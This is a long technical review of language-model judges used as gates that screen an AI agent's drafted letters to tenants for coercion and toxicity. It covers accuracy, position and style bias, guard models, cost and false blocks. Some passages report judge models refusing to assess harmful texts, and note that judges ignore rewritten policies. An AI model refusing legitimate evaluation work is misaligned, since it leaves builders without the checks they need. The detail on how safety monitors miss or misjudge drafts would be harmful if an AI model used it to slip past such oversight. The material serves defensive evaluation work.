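**Ranking two answers correctly doesn't show that a judge can give a reliable verdict on one.** Even the 85% for single-answer grading measures comparisons, because the researchers converted each pair of scores into a preference. Suppose a judge correctly ranks draft C above draft B, scoring them 9 and 7 for acceptability. A gate that blocks anything below 5 would send both, even if B should be blocked. The researchers also warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, so a threshold chosen for one judge may not suit its replacement.

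*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on single verdicts. The study tested 54 judges on scoring individual answers for factual accuracy against a correct answer. Kappa between human experts was 0.801, and 27 of the judges agreed with the experts about as well or were even more consistent. Judges can therefore give sound verdicts on single texts when they have an answer key. For coercion, the nearest equivalent to an answer key is a statement of what the sender has a right to do.

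**A judge of helpfulness may not be a good judge of harm.** The criteria in the default prompt were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Draft B is clear, polite and likely to get the rent paid, so it could do well on most of these. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their paper "largely neglects safety". *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that the answers that won pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

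**A small model can do what the strongest one did.** In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reran MT-bench with 21 newer judges and also tested them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The first two judges in this table were among the strongest available in spring 2026, and four are small or low-cost models.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-bench, ties left out | Agreement on JudgeBench |
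|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Almost every judge now scores about 80% on MT-bench, including an open model with 8 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, the same small model scores not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A good MT-bench score is therefore weak evidence of how a small judge will handle difficult cases. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some might do better without that restriction, though they would cost more to run.

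A larger model doesn't always help, though. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores with those of a checking program on whether agents had called the right software tools. On hard requests with no reference answer, all six came out between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. When the judge lacks a fact it needs, such as the terms of a lease, a larger model may not make up for it.

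**A judge that does well on balanced choices can do poorly when harm is rare.** In a comparison without ties, either answer may be the better one, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose a judge is right about 85% of harmful drafts and 85% of acceptable ones, and screens 1,000 drafts with the 2% base rate of the earlier example. It stops 17 of the 20 harmful drafts but also blocks 147 acceptable ones, so about nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Kappa is only 0.15. Zheng and colleagues give no separate error rates for harmful and acceptable texts because their data contain no such labels. Their 85% agreement figure therefore can't be used to estimate recall or the false-block rate.

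Even on the original task, correcting for chance makes the result less impressive. If chance agreement is 50%, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties counted, 66% agreement and chance agreement of one third give a kappa of about 0.49. Norman and colleagues found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 for their 21 judges on MT-bench, while raw agreement was 79% to 85%. They attribute this gap to chance. But their agreement figures leave out ties and their kappas appear to include them, which probably explains much of the gap.

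The human votes are not a very reliable standard either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalysed them using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and found 0.478 among humans and 0.396 between GPT-4 and humans.

Zheng and colleagues expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt, but they did not test this. The expectation is reasonable, because GPT-4 had matched the preferences of both graduate students and anonymous website visitors using only a short list of loosely defined criteria. However, their experiments also show that changing the prompt can have unpredictable effects. When they asked judges for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, while GPT-4's fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. The study gives a builder good reason to try a language model as a judge of coercion, but no estimate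 of how well it will do.

### Order, length and style in newer judges

Bias toward the first of two answers can't affect a gate that reads one draft at a time, but it matters if a builder uses a judge to choose between an original draft and a revision. Newer models still show this bias. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, averaged over 17 judges. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 3.8% and 2.2%, and for Qwen 3 8B they were 18.9% and 36.7%. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, which came from pairs of nearly equal answers.

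Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, almost always giving the same verdict when given the same pair in the same order again. So if a gate's judge gives the same result twice on a draft, that is weak evidence that the result is right.

The direction of the bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model favoured the second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it much more strongly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that they also favoured the first answer when asked which was safer, and only 64.2% of those verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

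Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five current models, based on a test that used pairs of identical answers. But the 2023 judges also correctly called such pairs ties.

Even when a judge scores one draft at a time, the order of the options in the rubric can affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave judges one text and a list of five possible scores with descriptions, then rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. The bias remained when there were only two options, as in a yes/no rubric. When one prompt asked about several criteria, their order also changed the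 scores, so putting the toxicity question before the coercion question could affect both answers. Averaging the scores from a few random orders helped the most biased judges, but each extra order requires another call to the judge.

Length and style can also influence a judge that scores a single draft, though apparently less than one that compares two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers and made the losing one more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. Models with 3 billion parameters did about as well at separate scoring as models with 70 billion. The 9% measures how often a different answer scored higher, so it doesn't show how often such edits would push a draft across a gate's threshold.

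Findings on length bias differ, partly because the studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik compared answers with padded versions nearly three times as long, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, a clear preference for padding, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. Llama was also one of Norman's judges, so a judge can evidently show almost no correlation across ordinary answers and still prefer padding when the content is the same. Small models don't always favour length more than large ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, Llama 3.3 70B favoured long answers more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

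Soumik found that formatting had the largest effects. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human raters.

In a letter about rent, tone matters more than formatting. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested models that judge which of two answers is safer. It added features common in safe answers, such as an apology or an offer to help with something else, and found that the judges were not robust to these additions. Draft B would still threaten to tell Dana's employer even if it opened with "We are sorry to have to raise this" and closed with an offer to arrange a payment plan.

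## Choosing the judge model

Five kinds of software could screen the property manager's drafts. They differ most in whether a builder can change the definition of harm by editing text or must retrain the model.

| Kind of judge | What it returns | Can it take a new definition of coercion without retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Match or no match | Only as more words |
| Small trained classifier | A score for each category it has learned | No |
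| Guard model with fixed categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | No |
| Guard model that reads a policy | A label, sometimes with reasoning | Yes |
| Low-cost general model with a rubric | Whatever the rubric asks for, such as a verdict and a quotation | Yes |

A keyword list takes almost no compute, but it can't distinguish draft B from draft D. A small classifier can learn subtler patterns. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier infers the policy from thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. Changing a definition therefore requires new labels and retraining. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the company's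 newer models that read a policy.

Training examples of coercion are hard to find. If 4 in every 1,000 drafts are polite threats, as in the earlier example, people would have to read 250,000 drafts to find 1,000 threats. A builder could have a language model write the threats instead, but the classifier might then learn that model's style rather than what makes a message a threat.

### Guard models with fixed categories

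A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. One of the best known is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories, none of which is coercion. The closest is non-violent crimes, which might cover blackmail. The list also has no category for ordinary insults, only for hate and defamation, so the model could miss draft A as well as draft B.

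The 22 categories in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* come closer, as they include harassment, threat and manipulation, but not coercion. Another NVIDIA guard model has the same categories plus "other", according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 covers social bias, jailbreaks, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and general harm, according to Ollama, a service for running open models.

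A "threat" category would be useful for B, but it might also flag C because the label doesn't account for what the sender has a right to do. Guard models also do a slightly different job from a gate's judge. Most check whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful and whether the chatbot provides it, while a gate's judge has to catch drafts that would themselves do harm if sent, such as a coercive letter.

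### Guard models that read a policy

Newer guard models accept the definition as part of the input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of its two versions has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion at a time. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts user-supplied criteria, and has a thinking mode and a mode that returns only the score.

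A much smaller example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), with 4 billion parameters. It can answer at once or write a short reasoning trace first. Reasoning costs time, and it doesn't reliably help. NVIDIA reports results as F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gate in the earlier table has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Reasoning raised Nemotron's score from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy written for a game developer, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for a film producer. The other policies in these tests covered subjects such as finance, tax and book publishing, and none was about coercion.

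OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 43.6%, slightly above the much larger GPT-5 (43.2%) and well above the general model it was built from (32.1%). Under this scoring, even a fairly accurate judge gets a low score. With five policies, a judge that got each label right 85% of the time, independently, would score 44%. Still, the low scores are some reason to ask about toxicity and coercion in separate calls.

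### General models with a rubric

Special safety training may matter less than the prompt. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, compared guard models with general models on eight sets of texts, most of them from standard safety benchmarks. These are some of the averages:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 77% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82% | 0.78 |
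| gpt-oss-20b with a simple prompt | 83% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B with a simple prompt | 63% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B with a reasoning prompt | 86% | 0.84 |

The general model gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the version trained for safety work. Changing the prompt nearly doubled Llama's F1. In the researchers' own system, two models generate opposing arguments about the text over two rounds, and a third outputs the verdict, which takes five calls in total. With Llama, this system averaged 86% and 0.84, the same as the reasoning prompt.

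Guard models do worse still when the criterion is unusual. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested models on detecting undesired content, including text that could damage a brand's reputation. Across all these tests, each guard model did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size or smaller. Granite Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories, all within its intended use. Coercion, as the rubric defines it, is closer to the brand test than to any category guard models are built to detect.

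A general model with a rubric is therefore the most sensible starting point for coercion, and a guard model that reads a policy is the cheaper alternative to test against it. A small classifier is easier to justify for toxicity, because the harm is in the wording and labelled examples are plentiful.

### Does the judge use the definition?

A model that takes a definition as input may still fail to apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this on 13 judges: ten general models, from a 3-billion-parameter one to GPT-5.2, and three guard models. The judges first labelled texts under an ordinary safety policy covering misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child abuse, and violence and hate. The study then changed the policy. One version made all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed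 topic unsafe, even in a request for help.

The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the judges' verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages, but only about 5% changed. Removing the original policy barely affected accuracy. The judges had apparently been applying what they learned in training, which happened to match the original policy.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar definition when it didn't conflict with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them labelled more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Of the three guard models, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's model did much worse, but gpt-oss-safeguard did not.

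This matters for draft C, which a judge may block because it has learned that letters threatening consequences are bad, even though the rubric makes an exception for lawful steps. Alloula and colleagues did not test coercion, but a builder can check for the problem by running the judge twice on the same labelled drafts, once with the full rubric and once with only the question "Is this coercive?" If the verdicts are the same, the rubric is having no effect.

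Neutral labels may help and are worth testing, but they can also lower accuracy. With categories 1 and 2 in place of "safe" and "unsafe", and no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. Under the policy on self-harm and sexual content, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But under the stricter policy, when the judges rated chatbot replies to the same prompts, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

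The judges made better use of facts they didn't already know. The researchers wrote 194 prompts containing recent slang or events, such as "LeBron" used as a euphemism. Explaining the slang or event raised F1 by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. A judge can't know Dana's lease from training either, so getting it to use clause 12 may be easier than getting it to accept an unusual definition of coercion.

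GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges most responsive to a changed policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Responsiveness was not correlated with accuracy, so a high score on a safety benchmark does not mean a judge will follow the builder's rubric well.

### Model size and unusable answers

Biskupski and Kleber provide the broadest evidence on model size. They started with 37 general models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, and five prompts. The models judged 534 texts in eight categories, such as harmful behaviour, personal information and successful jailbreaks. One person had labelled the texts.

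The researchers first tested only whether each model could return its verdict in JSON, a structured format that a program can read. Seven models failed to do so at least 90% of the time, nearly all of them with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers then removed models with low F1 scores, using a lower threshold for small ones. Of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B remained. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and Qwen2.5 14B also did well.

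Format problems returned when the task became more complex. Each jailbreak text contained two questions and two answers, and the longest prompt added detailed rules and worked examples. With that prompt, open models of up to 32 billion parameters gave correctly formatted verdicts on these texts only 74% to 85% of the time. Some models also invented a verdict, such as "somewhat similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not similar". A gate's prompt is at least as complicated, since it contains a rubric, a lease, a rent account and earlier messages.

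Newer small models are probably better at this, but Alloula and colleagues still excluded GPT-5-nano and Llama 3 8B because more than 2% of their answers were unusable. A builder can reduce such failures with a provider's structured-output feature, which forces the reply into a fixed format, and gpt-oss-safeguard supports this.

Refusals are harder to fix. A judge has to read harmful text, and some models respond to a request to assess it as if they had been asked to take part. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content. They had to exclude OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because the provider's content filter blocked the texts before the models could judge them. In Alloula and colleagues' tests on one benchmark of unsafe requests, content filtering prevented a usable answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 10% of the time.

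A letter about rent is much milder than most of these texts, so refusals should be rarer, but the judge is most likely to refuse the worst drafts. If it refuses one harmful draft in ten and the gate sends whatever it can't judge, recall can't exceed 90%. Both studies left unusable answers out of their accuracy calculations, but a gate has to either send or hold every draft. LiteLLM would send the message when a verdict is missing, whereas *Nemotron Content Safety* describes a software wrapper for NVIDIA's guard model that treats a missing verdict as a failure. For letters to tenants, the gate should hold any draft without a verdict for a person to review.

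Small judges also give worse explanations for their verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber rated 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations as high quality, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. A gate that sends the judge's explanation to the agent so it can revise the draft would pass on those errors.

Asking a model to check its own work did not help. Six models received their original task and answer with an instruction to correct any mistakes, and almost every combination of model and prompt got worse. F1 fell by only about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the two smallest models lost the most. A second call is better made to a different, stronger model.

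### Should the judge come from another model family?

LiteLLM's sample configuration uses one Claude model to judge another. Such pairings may be prone to self-preference, a tendency for models to rate their own output, or that of related models, too favourably. Zheng et al. had too little data to determine whether this tendency exists, and the evidence on safety verdicts is also limited. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) asked models whether responses to harmful requests were refusals. Some models classified responses from their own family as refusals when GPT-5 did not. But smaller open models' verdicts also matched people's poorly or inconsistently across all 20 systems tested, so the cause could be poor judgment rather than favouritism.

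If an agent writes a threatening draft because its training left it with a poor sense of what counts as a threat, a judge with similar training may miss the threat too. This is a reason to prefer a judge from a different model family than the agent's, but it doesn't justify choosing a worse judge. A builder should compare candidates on drafts that the agent actually wrote, and use a different family to decide between judges that do about equally well.

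If the agent and judge share a provider, an outage may stop both, and no drafts go out. With separate providers, the agent keeps writing when only the judge's provider fails, so it matters more whether the gate fails open or closed. If the agent and judge share a model deployment in LiteLLM, repeated judge failures can make the proxy temporarily stop using that deployment for both.

### A cheap first pass

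A builder can also use two judges, a small one that reads every draft and a stronger one that reads only some. OpenAI does this in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out relevant content and a reasoning model then examines it. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's recent launches.

The usual proposal is to send uncertain cases to the stronger judge. Signs of uncertainty include a score near the threshold and a missing fact. But the small judge can be confidently wrong. It might give B a high score because the letter is polite, and the letter would never reach the stronger judge.

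For coercion, it would be safer to give the first judge an easier, broader question: does the draft contain a request and mention any unwelcome consequence? B and C both do, so they go to the stronger judge, which has the lease and decides whether the manager may impose the consequence. A friendly reply about a broken boiler doesn't need a second check. The first judge also has to send possible insults to the stronger judge, or A would get through.

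Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts are harmful. The first judge sends 1,000 drafts to a stronger judge, including 180 of the harmful ones. The stronger judge blocks 90% of the harmful drafts it sees and 5% of the acceptable ones. Together, the two judges stop 162 harmful drafts and 41 acceptable ones, for a recall of 81% and a precision of 80%. With the same error rates, the stronger judge alone would stop 180 harmful drafts but also 490 acceptable ones.

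The real improvement would be smaller. The acceptable drafts that reach the second judge are mostly ones like C, which are harder than average, so the second judge would probably block more than 5% of them. But recall is certain to fall, because the second judge can't catch anything the first one misses.

### Cost and delay for 10,000 drafts a day

A judge's price depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the draft takes 300 tokens, the rubric 500, and the lease terms, rent account and earlier messages 1,200, for a total of 2,000. A fixed-category guard model needs no rubric or lease, so it reads 500 tokens and writes 10. The low-cost general model writes 100, and the policy-reading guard model and the strong judge each write 300, including reasoning.

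The fixed-category model costs $0.18 per million tokens, according to *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a page from the hosting company DeepInfra. The other prices and the delays are assumptions. The assumed prices per million tokens are $0.20 for the policy-reading guard model, $1 for input and $5 for output for the low-cost general model, and $5 for input and $25 for output for the strong judge.

| Judge | Cost per day | Delay per draft |
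|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Almost nothing | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Small classifier | Under $1, plus labelling and training | 0.02 seconds |
| Guard model with fixed categories | $0.92 | 0.2 seconds |
| Guard model that reads a policy | $4.60 | 2 seconds |
| Low-cost general model | $25 | 1.5 seconds |
| Low-cost model, then strong judge for 10% | $42.50 | 1.5 seconds for most, 7.5 for the rest |
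| Strong judge on every draft | $175 | 6 seconds |

With the low-cost general model, 20 million input tokens cost $20 and 1 million output tokens cost $5, for a total of $25 a day. Separate calls for toxicity and coercion would roughly double that. Adding a full 10,000-token lease to every call would cost another $100 a day, so it is cheaper to extract the relevant clauses once.

Delays in practice may be longer than the published ones. Artificial Analysis timed most models on powerful processors with one request at a time, and measured on the machine running the model. A real gate also has to wait for the network and for other requests. If the agent writes all 10,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, one arrives every 2.9 seconds on average. A judge that takes 2 seconds and handles one draft at a time would be busy about 70% of the time, and a burst of reminders on the first of the month would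 form a queue, though the wait hardly matters for letters and emails.

A builder can also run an open model on rented hardware, which avoids sending tenants' records to another company. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, one processor running all day costs $60, much more than the hosted guard model costs at this volume.

None of these sums is large compared with the cost of people's time. At the 3.1% false-block rate from the earlier example, the gate would stop about 300 acceptable drafts a day. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours. If using a strong judge on every draft halved the false blocks, it would save five hours of review for an extra $150.

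## How accurate judges are on toxicity

A stronger judge is worth paying for only if it makes fewer mistakes, and researchers have measured judges' mistakes far more thoroughly for toxicity than for coercion. Toxicity is mostly visible in the wording, so people can label comments in bulk. According to Perspective API's *Research*, one public competition used about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Developers have trained many classifiers on such data, and a builder can test a judge on several public benchmarks before labelling any drafts.

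### How people label toxicity

For most datasets, people rate existing texts. In ToxiGen, for example, they scored machine-written statements about social groups from 1 to 5. HateCheck instead uses short cases written to expose particular mistakes, with labels that annotators then confirmed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you", which both contain "queer" although only the second is hateful.

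How much raters agree depends heavily on the texts. Individual annotators had a balanced accuracy of 99% on the English HateCheck cases that Sabadin and colleagues used, but HateCheck includes only cases on which most annotators agreed. Raters agree much less on slurs that a group has reclaimed and now uses with pride or affection. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people to rate posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, barely above chance. The raters had no training for the task and came from AI research networks, so other groups might agree more or less.

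Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Label errors make any score based on those labels less reliable. If 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a judge that is always right will score 90%, and one that has learned the raters' mistakes may score higher. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model, reports that its developers checked some of the model's apparent false blocks by hand and judged some of them correct. Although they were assessing their own model, the same check is worth doing before rejecting a judge.

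### Recall and false blocks in small models

A small model can do well if it has training data for the task. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DSTC12, a research competition that admitted only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. In its safety task, systems judged whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The organisers ranked systems by ROC-AUC, the chance that a system gives a random unsafe reply a higher risk score than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1.

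Only two teams entered the competition. The winner, which seems to have trained models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on the competition's data, scored 0.965 on replies in several languages. The other team prompted Qwen2.5-7B and scored 0.852, while the organisers' baseline, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored 0.810. On replies whose harm depended on a particular country's customs or laws, all three scored between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

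These results cover more than toxicity, since hate was one of seven hazards, which also included violent crime and self-harm. ROC-AUC also isn't tied to a particular threshold, so a builder can't use it to work out how many drafts a gate would miss or wrongly block.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both errors. Six open models decided whether to flag texts from seven benchmarks, including ToxiGen and a set of online conversations called ToxiChat. ToxiGen and ToxiChat each supplied about 100 toxic and 100 acceptable texts. Hu left out ToxiGen statements with a middling score of 3, which makes the test easier than real screening.

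| Judge | Recall, ToxiChat | False-block rate, ToxiChat | Recall, ToxiGen | False-block rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 7% | 98% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 27% | 100% | 61% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34% | 2% | 28% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 86% | 99% | 94% |

Models of about the same size make very different mistakes. On ToxiGen, Mistral-7B flagged 61% of the acceptable statements, while OLMo-2-7B missed 72% of the toxic ones. Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, so its 99% recall doesn't show that it can tell toxic statements from acceptable ones.

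Qwen2.5-7B looks much better, but three quarters of its blocks would still be mistakes in the earlier example, where 16 of every 1,000 drafts were insulting. At its ToxiChat error rates, it would stop 13 of those 16 and block 39 drafts that insult nobody. Routine rent reminders are probably easier to judge than online conversations. But the 4% false-block rate is based on only about four wrongly blocked texts, and the true rate on such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

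Hu also tested low-cost commercial models and guard models, but reports only their averages across benchmarks, which include jailbreaks and other harmful requests. The averages for guard models leave out a benchmark of everyday moral judgments.

| Judge | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 83.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 5.7% |
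| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on one benchmark because their training data overlapped with it. ShieldGemma's recall was low partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Large models may make far fewer mistakes on ordinary toxicity than small ones. To check the benchmark labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 texts from ToxiChat. Their kappas with the original labels were 0.92 and 0.84, or one or two disagreements each. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of the small models' errors on ToxiChat are real mistakes by the models rather than mislabeling by the raters.

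### Repeated questions and changed scales

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine large models on 100 borderline ToxiGen texts, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. When the judges answered yes or no, repeating the prompt changed 5.1% of verdicts on average. Adding a string of random characters, with an instruction to ignore it, changed 8.3%. Reversing the order of two opposing arguments about the text changed 2.8%.

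On a scale from 1 to 5, the same tests changed only 1.1%, 1.8% and 0.9% of verdicts. But the researchers generally counted a change on this scale only if the score moved by at least two points. A gate that blocks drafts scoring 4 or more would stop a draft whose score moved from 3 to 4, which the study would not count as a change. The lower figures therefore don't show that a five-point scale makes a gate more stable.

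The researchers did not reword the prompt, because a small change in a policy's wording can change the right verdict. Hu tested rewording on four small models, though not on the toxicity benchmarks. Rewording rarely changed whether a model mostly over-flagged or under-flagged, but it could change the rates a lot. For example, on prompts that only sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B's false-block rate fell from 97% to 49%.

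Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" had an even larger effect on some models. On the moral-judgment benchmark, the swap raised the share of acceptable actions that OLMo-2-7B flagged from 3% to 73%. A builder who edits a small judge's rubric or answer format therefore needs to measure its error rates again.

### Harmless texts that look toxic

False blocks often have a simple cause. If slurs and the names of minority groups appear mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Sabadin and colleagues tested this with HateCheck. The harmless cases included quoted or negated hate, swearing that targets nobody, mentions of identity groups and reclaimed slurs. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results in English:

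| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% |

Making the keyword list longer cut its misses to 45.7% but raised its false flags to 70.2%. The larger Qwen3Guard did better than the smaller one on both measures in English, but it missed more implicit hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

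The smallest guard model flagged about 65% of counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it. A gate could make the same mistake if the property manager's agent apologised for draft A by writing, "We should never have called you a pathetic, lazy freeloader." The rubric's exception for quoted language covers this case, but a guard model with fixed categories doesn't use the rubric.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a general model with a rubric. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues, who work for or advise a company that sells harm-detection systems, chose cases that are hard to tell apart. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four general models had balanced accuracies of 95% to 97% on HateCheck.

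**Mentions of identity.** A judge with high accuracy can still treat groups unequally. In the same study, changing only the group named in each hateful sentence reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the sentence templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. A judge could therefore catch an insult to one tenant and miss the same insult to a tenant from another group.

Harmless mentions of identity still cause false blocks too. In Hu's tests, five of the six models flagged acceptable texts more often on ToxiGen, whose statements are about groups, than on ToxiChat. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a text in which a person said that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing.

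**Dialect and slang.** *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for standard American English. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that one classifier marked 8% of harmless examples of queer slang as toxic, and another marked 31%.

Evidence on language-model judges is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on African American Language, but this measures which answer a model prefers, not whether it calls a text toxic. There appears to be no published false-block rate by dialect for a judge with a rubric, so a builder whose agent writes in its owner's style or quotes tenants will have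 to measure it.

**Reclaimed slurs.** *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. Their agreement with the raters' majority verdict ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Some of the low agreement comes from the labels, since the raters often disagreed with each other. But rater disagreement can't explain the failure of WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use.

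Defining reclaimed use in the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's prompt saying that reclaimed language did not violate the policy. The average risk score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hateful ones. An exception in a rubric can therefore let harmful drafts through, so a builder should test it on both reclaimed and hateful uses.

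### Contempt without insults

Toxic text that judges miss tends to contain none of the words that a classifier associates with abuse. Hu gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, and OLMo-2-7B missed it, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it.

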